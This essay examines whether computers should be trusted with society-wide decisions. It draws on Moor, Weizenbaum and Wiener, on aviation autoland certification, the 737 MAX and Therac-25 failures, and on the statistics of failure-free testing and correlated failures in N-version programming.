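# Should computers decide matters of global welfare? The limits of justified trust in machine decisions

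## What does it mean to let a computer decide for a whole society?

Whether computers should decide matters of global welfare is an old question in computer ethics. It concerns delegation, which means giving a system the authority to act on its own decision rather than asking it for advice. People already delegate some decisions to machines. Autopilots land airliners, and automatic systems shut down nuclear reactors when the instruments show trouble. Engineers call these systems life-critical because their failure can directly kill people. Over the decades, various people have proposed also letting computers plan an economy, set public policy or answer a warning of nuclear attack. Those decisions would be society-wide, because they affect a whole population and most of its members cannot opt out. Critics have argued since the 1970s that delegating them would require more trust than any available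 evidence can justify.

The worry goes back at least to the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960), who warned in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* that machines could act too fast for their owners to stop them. In 1976 Joseph Weizenbaum, the MIT computer scientist who had written the early chatbot ELIZA, argued in *Computer Power and Human Reason* that some tasks should be kept away from computers however clever they became. The philosopher James Moor (1979), in *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?*, then drew distinctions that make the dispute easier to argue about. In 1985 computer scientists disagreed over whether anyone could trust the software for a proposed American shield against nuclear missiles. General-purpose AI systems, which take on many kinds of task without a separate program for each, have since brought the question back. Deborah Johnson (2025),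 in *Moor's 'Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?'*, writes that current talk about AI has kept her thinking about Moor's paper in recent years.

### Computing, advising and acting without approval

Moor separates three jobs that a computer can do in a decision, the simplest of which is calculation. He imagines a company spokesman who announces that a computer has decided on a 20% layoff, when the computer only worked out which 20% of the employees had the least seniority. Someone else decided that there should be layoffs, set their number, and chose seniority as the criterion.

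A computer can also advise. MYCIN, a program from the 1970s, recommended antibiotics for hospital patients with bacterial infections. The physician entered laboratory results, allergies and the state of the patient's kidneys, and the program gave its conclusions about the organism and proposed a treatment. The physician then decided whether to follow the advice.

In the remaining case, the only one that counts as delegation, the computer acts without needing anyone's approval first. An implantable defibrillator, for example, detects a dangerous heart rhythm and delivers a shock. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, groups it with airbags and anti-lock brakes, which must work too quickly for a person to intervene.

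Engineers often divide automation into finer levels. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank drew up ten in 1978, running from full human control to full computer autonomy, and the car industry uses a similar scale with six levels of self-driving. Shneiderman thinks these scales mislead because each step up implies that the human gives up some control. He would rather measure automation and human control separately. An elevator, for example, does nearly everything by itself, but its passengers still think of themselves as operating it. On his two scales, delegation combines high automation with low human control.

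### Moor's three distinctions

Moor distinguishes a narrow and a broad sense of "making a decision" to answer the objection that computers do not really decide anything. In the narrow sense, making a decision is just arriving at a course of action, as when someone picks a card for a conjuror. In the broad sense, it also includes finding out what the options are, weighing them, and selecting one on that basis. The objector accepts that a computer can decide in the narrow sense, much as a coin can, but denies that it can decide in the broad sense.

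Moor's counterexample is Arthur Samuel's checkers program. It could not explore every line of play, which Samuel estimated would involve about 10^40 choices of moves, so it looked a few moves ahead and scored each resulting position with a polynomial whose terms stood for features of the board. By playing large numbers of games, some against itself, it learned which features mattered and changed their weights. It played poorly at first but, Moor reports, eventually beat a human champion. Moor sees no reason not to call its choices decisions. He also doesn't think that deciding has to be conscious, since people make complicated driving decisions in heavy traffic while thinking about something else. For society-wide decisions, the broad sense of the word is the one that matters, because a computer that steered an economy would work out which options exist and how to trade them off, as well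 as make the final choice.

Moor also separates the ability to decide, which is competence, from the power to decide, which requires being in the right position and having the authority. Many Americans may have the ability to make presidential decisions, but only one at a time has the power, which comes from an election under the Constitution. Computers get power from whoever gives it to them, as the British Parliament explicitly did in the *Social Security Act 1998*. Under the Act, a benefit decision that falls to the minister may be made by an officer or "by a computer for whose operation such an officer is responsible". Services Australia, which runs Australia's benefit payments, lists a similar provision in Australian law.

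A legal power to automate decisions can also go unused. *Reforming Benefits Decision-Making* (2021), by the law-reform charity JUSTICE, reports that the British Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has stressed that it does not make automated decisions and automates only rules-based processing steps. Nor is a statute granting such a power evidence that computers decide well. Moor still insists on describing computers as making decisions. He argues that "to delegate decision making power is to delegate control," and he thinks people underrate what they are giving away when it is described in other terms.

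Later arguments rely mostly on a distinction between clear and fuzzy standards for judging whether a decision was right. Under clear standards, an observer can mark every decision, or every series of decisions, as correct or incorrect. For example, someone who bets on horses has a record after enough bets in different races, and if he routinely picks winners, it hardly matters that he can't explain how. Under fuzzy standards, at least some decisions can't be clearly marked either way. Moor's examples are a person choosing a career and a professor giving grades. Nobody can count the professor's "correct" grades, but a colleague can ask for the reasons behind each one. As standards get fuzzier, judging a decision depends more on the reasons for it.

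MYCIN falls in the middle. Experts disagree about the right therapy in some cases, so its recommendations could not be scored simply as right or wrong. But the program worked from more than 200 explicit rules and could explain how it had reached a conclusion, so a physician could check its reasoning. In a preliminary evaluation, experts found its recommendations acceptable in 75% of cases. Some decisions mix the two standards. For example, there is a right answer about whether a missile warning is genuine, but there may be no answer that everybody would accept about whether to fire back if it is.

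### How far a decision reaches, and whether anyone can undo it

An automatic landing puts at most a few hundred people at risk, plus anyone near the runway, and it succeeds or fails within minutes. A crash is irreversible for the people in it, but the harm stops there, and investigators can find the fault and have it fixed in other aircraft of the same type.

Benefit rules affect many more people. *Universal Credit statistics, 29 April 2013 to 8 January 2026* (2026) put the number of people on Universal Credit, Britain's main working-age benefit, at 8.4 million in January 2026, and the DWP (2026) counted 13.2 million people receiving the State Pension in August 2025. The 1998 Act is about applying rules, which is a separate task from setting them. A mistake in the rule or in the code recurs in every case it fits. The government can repay money it wrongly withheld, but by then people may have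 spent months without it.

So a decision's reach does not determine whether it can be reversed. Shneiderman sorts automated systems by how serious their mistakes are and how far anyone can repair them. He puts film recommendations at the bottom, trading algorithms in the middle and life-critical systems at the top. Trading algorithms are only in the middle, even though flash crashes have cost billions of dollars within minutes, because market managers with adequate logs can often repair the damage. Life-critical systems are at the top because they have to act rapidly and the results may be permanent.

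Economic decisions affect everyone in a country, and their results appear slowly. Wiener gives a small example of this problem, in which a bottle factory programmed for maximum output can bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier. A government can reverse an economic policy, but by the time it knows that it should, firms may have closed and workers may have moved away.

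Responding to a missile warning is the extreme case. Launch on warning means firing nuclear missiles when sensors indicate an attack, before any warhead has landed. The decision takes minutes, it affects the populations of at least two countries, and nobody can call the missiles back.

Wiener considered this case in 1960, when he thought it quite possible that learning machines would one day program the pushing of the button. Such a machine could not learn from real wars, because enough wars to teach it properly would probably wipe out humanity, and weapons would change too much between wars for the lessons to apply. Its makers would have to train it on war games instead. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country actually wanted, the machine might sacrifice national survival to achieve "a nominal victory on points".

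Wiener's general warning has two parts. People may be too slow to interfere, and the purpose they gave the machine may be only an imitation of the purpose they have. Either problem might be tolerable alone, but together they mean that the owners find out what they really asked for only after it has happened. Wiener thought a machine's ability to learn made this worse, because designers lose track of how it reaches its conclusions and so may not know that there is anything to stop. The checkers-playing machines he was writing about could already beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of practice.

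### The argument in steps

The case against delegating society-wide decisions runs as follows.

1. People are justified in delegating a decision only if they have evidence that the system is competent, and the evidence has to be in proportion to the stakes.
2. Such evidence comes from a track record, from proof or simulation, or from a comparison with human deciders.
3. For society-wide decisions, each of these sources is missing or weak.
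4. Human supervision does not fill the gap.
5. So delegating society-wide decisions to computers goes beyond what is justified.

Moor already argued for much of premise 1. He wanted people to ask, whenever a computer decides, what its competence is supposed to be and how anyone has demonstrated it. "The computer says so" should not count as an answer without rigorous testing. Premise 1 adds that the evidence required should increase with the stakes, so a program that can start a war needs stronger evidence than one that recommends films.

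Premise 2 needs some definitions. A track record is a system's observed successes and failures in real use. Proof here means formal verification, a mathematical demonstration that a program satisfies its specification, the written statement of what it is supposed to do. A simulation tests the system on a model of the world. A comparison sets the system's decisions beside those of the people who would otherwise make them. Moor, who regards a computer's competence as an empirical matter, thinks this is the comparison that matters. The machine's own justifications seem to be missing from the list, which is odd given how much they count under fuzzy standards. They probably belong with comparison, because judging whether a reason is good takes a competent person. MYCIN's 75% also came from experts' judgments.

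The argument depends most on premise 3. Wiener's remarks on push-button war are an early instance of it, since there is no usable experience of such a war and a simulation of one is only as good as its rules. But the premise also has to hold for benefit rules and economic planning. Governments do gather experience in those areas, so the premise will need different reasons there.

Premise 4 is a reply to people who would delegate decisions to a machine and keep somebody watching. "Supervision" here means that a person can step in, not that a person must approve every act, which would make the machine an adviser again. One reason for the premise is that a person may react too slowly, like the driver in Wiener's example who gets the information and reacts only after the car has hit the wall. Another is automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should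 make them doubt it. Moor feared something similar in 1979, when he wrote that even a computer's immediate users may accept its output too uncritically. He thought this especially important where computers have a part in decisions about launching missiles.

The conclusion is about what people have grounds to believe at a given time. A computer might be a superb economic planner without anyone yet being able to know it, and better evidence could later make it reasonable to let it decide. The conclusion also does not rule out using computers to calculate or advise on the same questions.

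### Competence and the right to decide

Many people who dislike the idea of government by computer would still object if evidence showed that computers decide well, because they think competence does not confer a right to decide. The right to make binding decisions for others, as distinct from the ability to make them well, is usually called legitimacy. Moor's distinction between power and ability allows for this objection, although he would forbid computers only from choosing our basic goals and values. The Institute for Ethics in AI's *Moral Responsibility and Decision-making Computers* presents the related objection that a decision by something that cannot understand pain or death differs in nature from one by a moral agent, even if it is no worse.

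Weizenbaum's warning is mostly about what it means to let a computer decide, though readers have often taken it for a claim about what computers can't do. The AI researcher John McCarthy read it that way in his review of Weizenbaum's book. In *A Response to John McCarthy*, Weizenbaum (1976) pointed out that he had set no limit on the intelligence a computer could in principle attain. He argued that a computer learns about the world differently from a human being, so its intelligence must remain alien to a certain range of human affairs. One of his examples was psychotherapy. McCarthy could see no objection to a machine therapist that cured people, and Weizenbaum answered that lobotomy "cures" certain disorders too. He feared that patients of such a machine would come to see themselves as mere objects.

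Weizenbaum made the same argument about judges. In a passage that Moor quotes, he grants that a computer might sometimes reach the "correct" ruling, but says its grounds would always be ones that "no human being should be willing to accept". Moor replied that an informed outsider can be competent, as a visiting physician may be among people whose way of life he does not share, and that a computer might one day give outstanding legal reasons for its rulings. This answers Weizenbaum if he is objecting that an outsider's reasons must be bad. It is a much weaker answer to the view that a defendant is owed judgment by another human being, because even a long record of good rulings could not settle whether that view is right.

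## Why do we trust aircraft that fly themselves?

Few airline passengers would say they have a right to have a human land their plane, so aviation is a good place to examine competence separately from legitimacy. Engineers and regulators have also worked hardest in this field to meet premise 1 of the argument, which requires evidence in proportion to the stakes. Pilots still land most flights by hand and use the automatic system mainly in poor visibility, but in thick fog everyone on board depends on it.

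### How an aircraft lands itself

An airliner that lands itself usually follows the two radio beams of the instrument landing system. A transmitter beyond the far end of the runway marks the centreline, and another near the touchdown point marks the descent path. Receivers on board measure how far the aircraft has strayed from each beam, and the flight control computers steer to reduce the error while an automatic throttle holds the speed. Close to the ground, a radio altimeter measures height by bouncing a signal off the surface. At about 50 feet the computers close the throttles and raise the nose, a manoeuvre called the flare, so that the aircraft settles onto the runway. The centreline beam then helps keep it straight while it slows down.

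A single set of equipment could do all this, and most of the extra equipment is there to deal with faults. One common design has three of everything, including receivers, altimeters and computers. The computers test themselves before the approach, and if any part fails, the pilots get no indication that an automatic landing is available. From then on, each computer compares its readings and commands with those of the other two. If one disagrees with the other two, they disconnect it.

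If a channel is lost above a set height, called the alert height, the pilots break off the approach and climb away for another attempt. Below that height, the two remaining channels complete the landing, which engineers call fail-operational behaviour. If their outputs then conflict, there is no majority, so both channels disconnect and the pilots take over at once. Engineers call this fail-passive behaviour, and it is safe only if the aircraft doesn't lurch when the channels disconnect.

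The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which approves aircraft in the United States, has written criteria for both kinds of system in *Airworthiness Approval of Airborne Systems used for Takeoff, Precision Approach, Landing*. A fail-operational system must still be able to align with the runway, flare and touch down after any single malfunction. A fail-passive system must leave the aircraft in trim. The pilot must always be able to disconnect the autopilot and either land or climb away. Below the alert height, the system must suppress the warning that it has lost its spare channel, presumably because the crew could not usefully act on it.

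Voting works only if the channels fail independently. In a common-cause failure, one fault makes several supposedly independent parts fail together. The radio beam can cause such a failure because an aircraft taxiing near the runway can reflect the centreline signal, and three healthy receivers would then give the same wrong position. Controllers therefore keep a protected area clear and leave longer gaps between arrivals. When fog covered Heathrow in December 2006, these precautions cut its capacity from about 60 landings an hour to about 30.

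The pilots also have work to do. Angle of Attack's *AIM DECODED* reproduces the FAA's instructions to check that the runway and its equipment are suitable, watch for poor performance and be ready to disengage the system. Pilots must also keep the system inside its operating envelope, the range of conditions it was designed, tested and approved for. For the Boeing 747-400, the limits are a headwind of 25 knots, a tailwind of 10 and a crosswind of 25, so pilots may have to land manually on a gusty day, even though they need the automatic system in fog.

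### Landing in fog

Automatic landing came from Britain, where fog and coal smoke could close Heathrow for days at a time. The government set up its Blind Landing Experimental Unit at the end of the Second World War, and British European Airways later ordered the Trident airliner with fog in mind. Engineers automated the landing in stages. At first the autopilot controlled only the aircraft's pitch during the flare, in good visibility, while a pilot steered and watched. They then automated the throttle and left the automatic steering engaged for longer and longer as the equipment improved. A Trident made a fully automatic landing at Bedford in March 1964, and on 10 June 1965 another made the first automatic touchdown with paying passengers, on a flight from Paris. The Trident did not have approval to land in the kind of fog that had prompted the project until May 1972.

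British engineers also worked to a numerical target of no more than one fatal accident in ten million automatic landings. To work out whether a design would meet it, they used fault trees, which are diagrams of the ways component failures can combine. The FAA's current criteria also set maximum probabilities. On a runway 150 feet wide, the chance that the outer wheels touch down more than 70 feet from the centreline must not exceed one in a million. The chance of banking so far that a wing or engine hits the ground must not exceed one in ten million.

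The evidence for these figures comes largely from simulations rather than from ten million real landings. In the simulations, wind, weight, approach speed and runway slope vary as often as they do in reality. The FAA also asks for roughly 100 approaches in the real aircraft, at least 95% of them successful below 500 feet. Applicants must also test difficult terrain, such as a 20-foot sea wall just before the runway. The short duration of the dangerous part helps too. For a fail-operational system, the FAA counts the risk of failure over the descent from 200 feet to touchdown, which takes less than half a minute.

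### What certification asks for

Regulators apply similar reasoning to the rest of an airliner. The manufacturer lists the ways each system can fail and classifies each failure by its worst plausible effect. The class determines how rare the failure must be and how carefully the manufacturer must develop any software involved.

| Class of failure | Typical effect | Highest acceptable rate per flight hour | Software level |
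|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 | D |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possible injuries | 1 in 100,000 | C |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million | B |
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion | A |

The bottom line of the table is the target for airliners, according to the aviation news publication The Air Current. It allows no more than one catastrophic event per billion flight hours. Regulators derived this target from the record of earlier airliners, which had about one serious accident per million flight hours, with about a tenth of those caused by failures of on-board systems. If an aircraft has about a hundred possible catastrophic failures, each is allowed a hundredth of that system-failure rate, or one per billion flight hours. Whether anyone can test for such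 a low rate is a separate problem. Regulators also require that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure seems.

Software fits badly into this scheme because it does not wear out, but fails when conditions expose an existing mistake. The industry's standard, called DO-178C since its 2011 revision, therefore assesses how the software was developed. Level D has 26 objectives and Level A has 71, including 30 that someone other than the developer must verify. At Level A, developers trace every requirement to the code that implements it and test that each condition in a decision can change the result by itself. The standard does not translate any level into a failure rate. Meeting Level A shows great care, which is weaker evidence than a measurement of reliability, although aviation's long experience with such software gives some reason to think that this care makes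 it reliable.

Checking continues after approval. NASA has let pilots and controllers report close calls confidentially since 1976. Investigators who work separately from the regulator examine accidents, and international guidance asks them to publish a final report within twelve months where possible (Wood, 2026, *NTSB Final Report*). In January 2025 an airliner and an Army helicopter collided near Washington, and 67 people died. A year later the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) presented 74 findings and 50 recommendations (Eno Center for Transportation, 2026, *NTSB Unveils Findings, Probable Cause and Recommendations from DCA Mid-air Collision Investigation*). The NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* lists 33 recommendations to the FAA itself. The board cannot force anyone to adopt its recommendations, but it can publicly embarrass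 a regulator, and few other industries have a similar body.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

All this machinery was in place when regulators approved the Boeing 737 MAX, and two of the aircraft crashed within five months.

Boeing made the MAX by putting larger engines on an existing design. The engines sat higher and further forward, and at steep nose-up angles they generated lift that made the control column feel lighter than the rules allow. To correct this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up and the nose pointed too steeply above the oncoming air, MCAS turned the horizontal stabilizer on the tail to push the nose down.

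The first version of MCAS acted only when it detected both a steep angle and a high g-force, and it could move the stabilizer by only 0.6 degrees. Boeing then found that it needed MCAS at low speeds too, so it dropped the g-force condition and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. The system could also act again a few seconds after the pilot corrected it. The aircraft had two sensors for the angle, but MCAS used only one on each flight.

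In its hazard analysis, Boeing classed an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as major. It assumed that pilots would take the movement for a runaway stabilizer, a fault they already trained for, and would counter it within a few seconds. Engineers tested this assumption in a simulator by making the stabilizer move. The NTSB pointed out in 2019 that they did not simulate a broken sensor, which would also have shaken the control column and set off warnings about speed and height. The pilots' manuals did not explain MCAS. Had Boeing classed the failure as catastrophic, the rule about single failures would have prohibited a design that depended on one sensor.

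On 29 October 2018, a sensor on Lion Air Flight 610 read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down more than twenty times before the aircraft hit the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. The same aircraft had the same problem the day before, and a different crew saved it by cutting power to the stabilizer motor. Their written report did not mention this, so the next crew did not learn of it.

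The FAA reminded pilots of the procedure and let the fleet fly while Boeing worked on new software. In December, FAA analysts estimated that, without a fix, the MAX might have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed after another sensor failed, and 157 people died, bringing the total to 346. The Ethiopian pilots cut the power, but the aircraft was then flying too fast for them to turn the stabilizer by hand. When they restored the power, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

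China grounded the MAX the next day. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) followed on 12 March, and the FAA on 13 March. The FAA did not let the MAX fly again until November 2020. The redesigned MCAS compares both sensors and stays off if they disagree. It acts only once each time the angle becomes too steep, and it cannot push harder than a pilot can pull. Pilots now have to practise handling the failure in a simulator.

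We can learn more from the crashes about the inputs to certification than about its targets. The table above works only if each failure is put in the right row, and Boeing chose the row by guessing how pilots would behave when surprised. The FAA was badly placed to catch the mistake because it had delegated much of the approval work to Boeing employees, and some of its own specialists did not know how much more powerful MCAS had become. Boeing had also had a warning about relying on one instrument. In 2009, near Amsterdam, a faulty radio altimeter made an older 737's automatic throttle close as if for touchdown while the plane was still almost 2,000 feet up. The crew noticed too late, and nine people died.

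The grounding is more encouraging, up to a point. Regulators could stop every MAX in the world within days because they had the legal power and airlines had other aircraft to fly. They also did not all have to agree, and the Chinese and European decisions left the FAA isolated. But regulators must also be willing to use their power, and the FAA let the MAX keep flying even though it had its estimate of future crashes three months before the second one.

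### Reactor shutdown and the Therac-25

A reactor shutdown system has an easier job than an autopilot because a reactor has a simple safe state. In many reactors, electromagnets hold the control rods above the core. Several sensor channels measure quantities such as pressure and temperature. In a typical arrangement of four channels, if the readings from any two cross a limit, the system cuts the current and the rods fall in within seconds, stopping the chain reaction. A power failure has the same effect. Since a needless shutdown costs money but rarely endangers anyone, designers can make the system act even when the readings are ambiguous. An aircraft in flight has no such safe state, so automatic landing needs a system that keeps working after a fault.

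Even a reactor's safe state, shutdown, requires continued cooling, because the fuel keeps producing heat from radioactive decay, at first about 6% of full power. At Fukushima in 2011, the operating reactors shut down automatically when the earthquake struck, as designed. The tsunami then knocked out the power for cooling, and three cores melted.

The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), shows what can happen without most of aviation's precautions. Earlier models had hardware interlocks that physically prevented a dangerous beam. AECL left several of these out of the Therac-25 and relied on software, some of it reused from the older machines. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the machine gave six patients massive overdoses, and at least three of them died. In one kind of accident, the operator corrected a typing error within about eight seconds,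 before the machine could reset its magnets, so the software did not register the change and the machine fired the wrong beam.

Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner, who investigated the accidents in 1993, found that AECL's safety analysis had put the chance of the computer selecting the wrong mode at four in a billion, with no apparent basis. That is close to aviation's target for catastrophic failures, so such a number is evidently weak evidence of safety by itself. After an early accident, AECL blamed a switch, changed it and claimed that the machine was at least 100,000 times safer. It told hospitals that overdoses were impossible, and the hospitals had no good way to learn of each other's accidents. A hospital physicist and an operator in Texas eventually worked out how to reproduce the fault.

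### When the alternative is no pilot at all

How much evidence we need before trusting a machine also depends on what would happen without it. Garmin's Emergency Autoland takes over a small aircraft when its pilot can no longer fly. A passenger can press a button to start it, or it can start by itself. It picks an airport, flies there, announces the emergency by radio, lands and shuts down the engines. The approved flight manual for the King Air, a twin-engine turboprop, allows its use only when the pilot is incapacitated.

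Garmin argued that a flight without a working pilot was already likely to crash, so the system did not need to be as reliable as an airliner's. The Air Current reports that the FAA and EASA generally agreed, though neither the FAA nor Garmin would say which requirements had been relaxed. The reasoning seems sound when the alternative is a probable crash, but it gives much less reason to use the system when a capable pilot is in the cockpit.

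On 20 December 2025, a King Air lost cabin pressure while climbing through 23,000 feet after leaving Aspen, Colorado. Garmin's Autoland system engaged by itself and landed the aircraft near Denver. In ABC News' *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system in 1st use* (2025), Garmin confirms that this was the system's first use from start to finish in an actual emergency. The system reported to air traffic control that the pilot was incapacitated, and early news stories repeated this. But AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025) includes a statement from the operator that both pilots had put on oxygen masks, were ready to take over, and had chosen to leave the system on because of ice, mountains and the unexplained loss of pressure.

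The choice may have been sensible, but Garmin had designed the system for a cockpit where nobody could act. The pilots could talk only on the emergency frequency unless they cancelled the landing. They also could not have learned from the flight manual that the system cannot climb away for a second attempt.

By October 2026, more than 2,500 aircraft had the system, up from about 1,700 at the time of the landing. Walsh (2026), in *Garmin Autoland Tops 2,500 Aircraft*, counts more than 15 models. Daleo (2026), in *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland*, reports that there had still been only one recorded activation in service. For now, the case for trusting the system rests on test flights and on how bad the alternative is, because one success with two pilots watching adds very little evidence.

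### Components that learn from data

The systems described so far run on software whose rules engineers wrote down. A neural network gets its behaviour from training examples, and no line of its code corresponds to a requirement such as "recognise the runway in rain". This undermines the tracing that DO-178C depends on. In 2024 EASA issued guidance that addresses the problem through what it calls learning assurance. Developers must define the conditions in which the component will work, show that the training data cover them, and test the finished model on data it has not seen. They must also freeze the model before approval. The guidance covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them. In November 2025 EASA opened a consultation on its first proposed rules based on this approach.

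The FAA's 2024 roadmap also separates models that have finished learning from models that keep learning in service. It starts with the first kind, and with uses where a mistake would do little harm. This is cautious but consistent with the rest of certification, since approval means little if the system can change afterward.

Such components may be used in air traffic control before they fly airliners. For a project developing AI agents for the job, Procter and Rouncefield (2025), in *Trustworthy AI*, watched British controllers at work and held discussions with 12 of them. The controllers already relied on software that predicts conflicts between aircraft, but had learned where it went wrong. One said that when he wanted an aircraft to climb, at least half of the conflicts it flagged were not real. In Procter and Rouncefield (2026), *Trust & Air Traffic Control*, controllers describe checking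 one tool against another, and they are trained never to rely on tools alone. To stay qualified, they must also spend at least 14 hours a month controlling traffic, which guards against the loss of skill that became notorious after the Air France 447 crash. The study is small and the tools only advise. But it suggests that an imperfect system can be safe when its users know its faults, which the MAX pilots had no chance to learn.

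### The conditions for trust

Trust in flight automation does not require anyone to think that the computer is wise. It rests on these conditions:

1. People agree on what counts as success, and usually find out within minutes whether they have achieved it.
2. The system stays inside an operating envelope that engineers have explored, and the physics is the same on every flight.
3. No single fault can cause a catastrophe, and the backups do not share a weakness.
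4. When the system fails, there is a safe fallback, such as a second approach or a manual landing.
5. Those who use it know what it does and where it tends to go wrong, and have enough practice to take over.
6. Someone with no stake in selling the product checks the hazard analysis, including what it assumes about people.
7. Many copies do the same task many times, users report faults, and independent investigators publish what they find.
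8. An authority can take the system out of service quickly, and the public can manage without it until engineers have fixed it.

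## How much can a record without failures prove?

Running a system until it fails would be the most direct way to check that it meets aviation's target of no more than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, but this would take far too long.

### The arithmetic of no failures

Suppose failures occur at random, at a constant average rate of r per hour. If we divide a test of T hours into n short intervals, each has a chance rT/n of containing a failure. The chance that none of them contains a failure is (1 − rT/n)^n, which approaches exp(−rT) as the intervals get shorter. So a system that fails once per thousand hours on average has a 37% chance of running for a thousand hours without failing, and a tester who accepted every system with a clean thousand-hour record would accept more than a third of the systems this bad.

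A stricter tester can make the test so long that a system with failure rate r would pass it only 5% of the time. After a pass, statisticians say they have 95% confidence that the rate is below r. Setting exp(−rT) equal to 0.05 gives rT = 3.0, so the test must last about 3/r hours. (This does not make it 95% probable that the system is good, because that also depends on how plausible it was beforehand.)

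To show that a system fails no more than once per billion hours, a tester needs about 3 billion hours without a failure, or some 342,000 years on one machine. Testing more machines at once shortens the wait, but not by enough. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, estimate that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that met this target would have about a 10% chance of one such failure in 30 years. That implies about 100 million flight hours over the fleet's lifetime, a thirtieth of the hours needed.

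Butler and Finelli (1993) reached the same conclusion at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They took a target of one failure per billion ten-hour flights and calculated how long testers would wait, on average, to see one failure. The wait was more than a million years with one machine and 114 years with 10,000. They added that test budgets rarely cover more than ten machines.

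They also considered whether debugging could shorten the wait. Programs improve as programmers remove bugs, so it might be possible to plot the improvement and extrapolate. In one program from an earlier experiment, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd bug would take about 340,000 years of running the program.

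The faults that cause the most failures tend to show up first. The remaining ones are harder to find, and removing each one helps less. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and only another long test would give much confidence that it hasn't.

### What past success says about the future

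The 3/r rule leaves out what the tester believed before the test. Littlewood and Strigini included it by using Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a belief given new evidence. They started with an observer who knew almost nothing and treated every failure rate as equally plausible. After t hours without a failure, this observer gives each possible rate λ a weight of t·exp(−λt), so high rates look unlikely. At any rate λ, the chance of surviving another s hours is exp(−λs). Averaging this over all the rates, with those weights, gives the observer's probability of another s hours without a failure, which is t/(t + s).

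When s equals t, the probability is one half. After a thousand hours without a failure, this observer therefore has only an even chance of seeing another thousand without one. For a 95% chance, the next period can be at most a nineteenth as long as the first, or about 53 hours.

Littlewood and Strigini admit that this starting point is rather unrealistic, since engineers usually know something about a system before they test it. They therefore asked what someone would have to believe beforehand to conclude, after 1,000 hours without a failure, that a system had a 50% chance of lasting a million hours. In one of their examples, the observer had to start by giving the system a 46% chance of lasting that long. Nearly all the confidence came from this prior belief, which would need its own justification.

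### Why backups fail together

The three computers in an automatic landing system protect against broken parts, but if they all run the same program, they all have the same bugs. In the 1970s, computer scientists proposed a remedy called N-version programming, in which separate teams write their own programs from the same specification and the programs vote on each output.

Suppose three such programs each go wrong once per million inputs. If they fail independently, the chance that a given pair fails on the same input is one in a trillion. There are three pairs, so the voting system fails about three times per trillion inputs. A tester could establish the one-in-a-million rate in a reasonable time and calculate the system's failure rate from it. But if the programs tend to fail on the same inputs, that calculation is wrong. The tester then has to measure directly how often they fail together,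 which takes about as long as testing one extremely reliable program.

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They gave 27 students at two American universities a specification, originally from an aerospace company, for a simple anti-missile program that had to examine radar reflections and decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked separately, and each program had to pass 200 test cases before entering the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a carefully checked reference program.

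Of the 27 programs, 23 gave correct results on more than 99.9% of the inputs, and six of those never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If the failures had been independent, this would have happened on only about 126. On each of two inputs, eight programs failed. Programs from both universities shared faults, and the most experienced real-time programmer in the group made several of the same mistakes as the others. Four students, for example, compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when the computer rounds its numbers.

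Programs written by separate teams can fail together even if the teams don't copy each other, because some inputs are hard for everyone. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and each program fails on a tenth of those and on nothing else. Each program then fails once per thousand inputs. If the failures were independent, two programs would fail together once per million inputs. Instead they fail together once per 10,000, a hundred times as often.

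Knight and Leveson did not conclude that voting was useless. They had studied one small problem, and they warned that the result might not extend to others. Interest in the method has revived because AI systems can now write many versions of a program cheaply. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with 48 AI-written versions and found 429 joint failures, when about 115 would be expected if the versions failed independently. Voting still helped, as groups of three averaged 131 failures, compared with 387 for single programs. The worst group failed 419 times, compared with 10,469 for the worst single program. But voting could not remove mistakes that most of a group shared, and many of the versions had used the wrong circle in the same geometry problem.

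Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues tested voting among AI-written versions of a program on 224 programming problems (*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, 2026). Voting achieved less than half of the improvement it would have if the versions had failed independently, and less than 30% when the same AI model wrote them all. So a government that got the same answer from five AI systems would have less evidence than five independent systems would give, and much less if the five were copies of one model.

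### Driverless cars

People can build a useful record for driving, because a fleet can drive constantly and human drivers crash often enough to provide a comparison. Deaths are rare, though. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives an American rate of about 1.1 to 1.4 deaths per 100 million miles since 2014. In 2016 the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, calculated that driverless cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they were no more deadly than human drivers. The 3/r rule gives this figure for a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

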